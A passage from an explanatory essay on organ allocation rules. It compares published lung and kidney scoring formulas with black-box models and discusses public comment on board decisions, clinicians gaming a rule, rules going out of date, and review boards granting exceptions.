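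Because the formulas are public, anyone can do this calculation, and patient groups could see exactly which points the board had taken away. The Lung Transplant Foundation joined the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation in opposing the change, and nearly 350 people sent comments through the foundation's website before the deadline in July 2026. But the public could comment only after the board had voted, so publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a board will consult people before changing it.

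### Gaming and rigidity

People can adapt their behaviour to a rule they can read. Doctors can't change a patient's height or blood type, but they decide whether to put her on a ventilator, which counts in the lung score's estimate of urgency. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation bridge to transplant* notes that needing ECMO now earns priority, so the score might affect how often doctors use it. This possibility is a reason to look for gaming, but it doesn't show that gaming happens. The extra points for distance could also help patients who can afford to register at a hospital near more donors.

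Sinha describes how the score could change behaviour without any cheating. If doctors see that moderately ill patients rarely get lungs, they may wait until their patients are sicker before referring them. Some patients would then arrive too frail to gain much from a transplant. Secrecy would not prevent this, because doctors would still see who got lungs, and it would mostly disadvantage patients whose doctors had less experience of the system. A transplant service could deter gaming more directly by checking whether some hospitals put similar patients on ventilators much more often than others.

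A fixed rule can also go out of date. In Pollack and colleagues' records, patients eventually accepted 79% of the kidneys from 2016–2019 but only 64% of those from 2023–2025. One of the tree's branches applies only to kidneys recovered before 2020, so it cannot apply to new ones. The previous US lung score began in 2005, and its risk formulas were ten years old when a revision took effect in 2015, according to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*.

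Black-box models also go out of date. A supplier can retrain one without telling patients, whereas a health service that changes a published weight should expect objections. Those objections can delay an improvement, but they can also reveal mistakes. OPTN avoided the delay of consulting the public first by holding an emergency vote, but the new weights still took almost six months to take effect.

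A published rule can leave room for unusual cases. If the lung formula fits a patient badly, the hospital can ask a review board for an exception, as it can for liver patients. The board then has to be able to explain why it made an exception for that patient and not for another.
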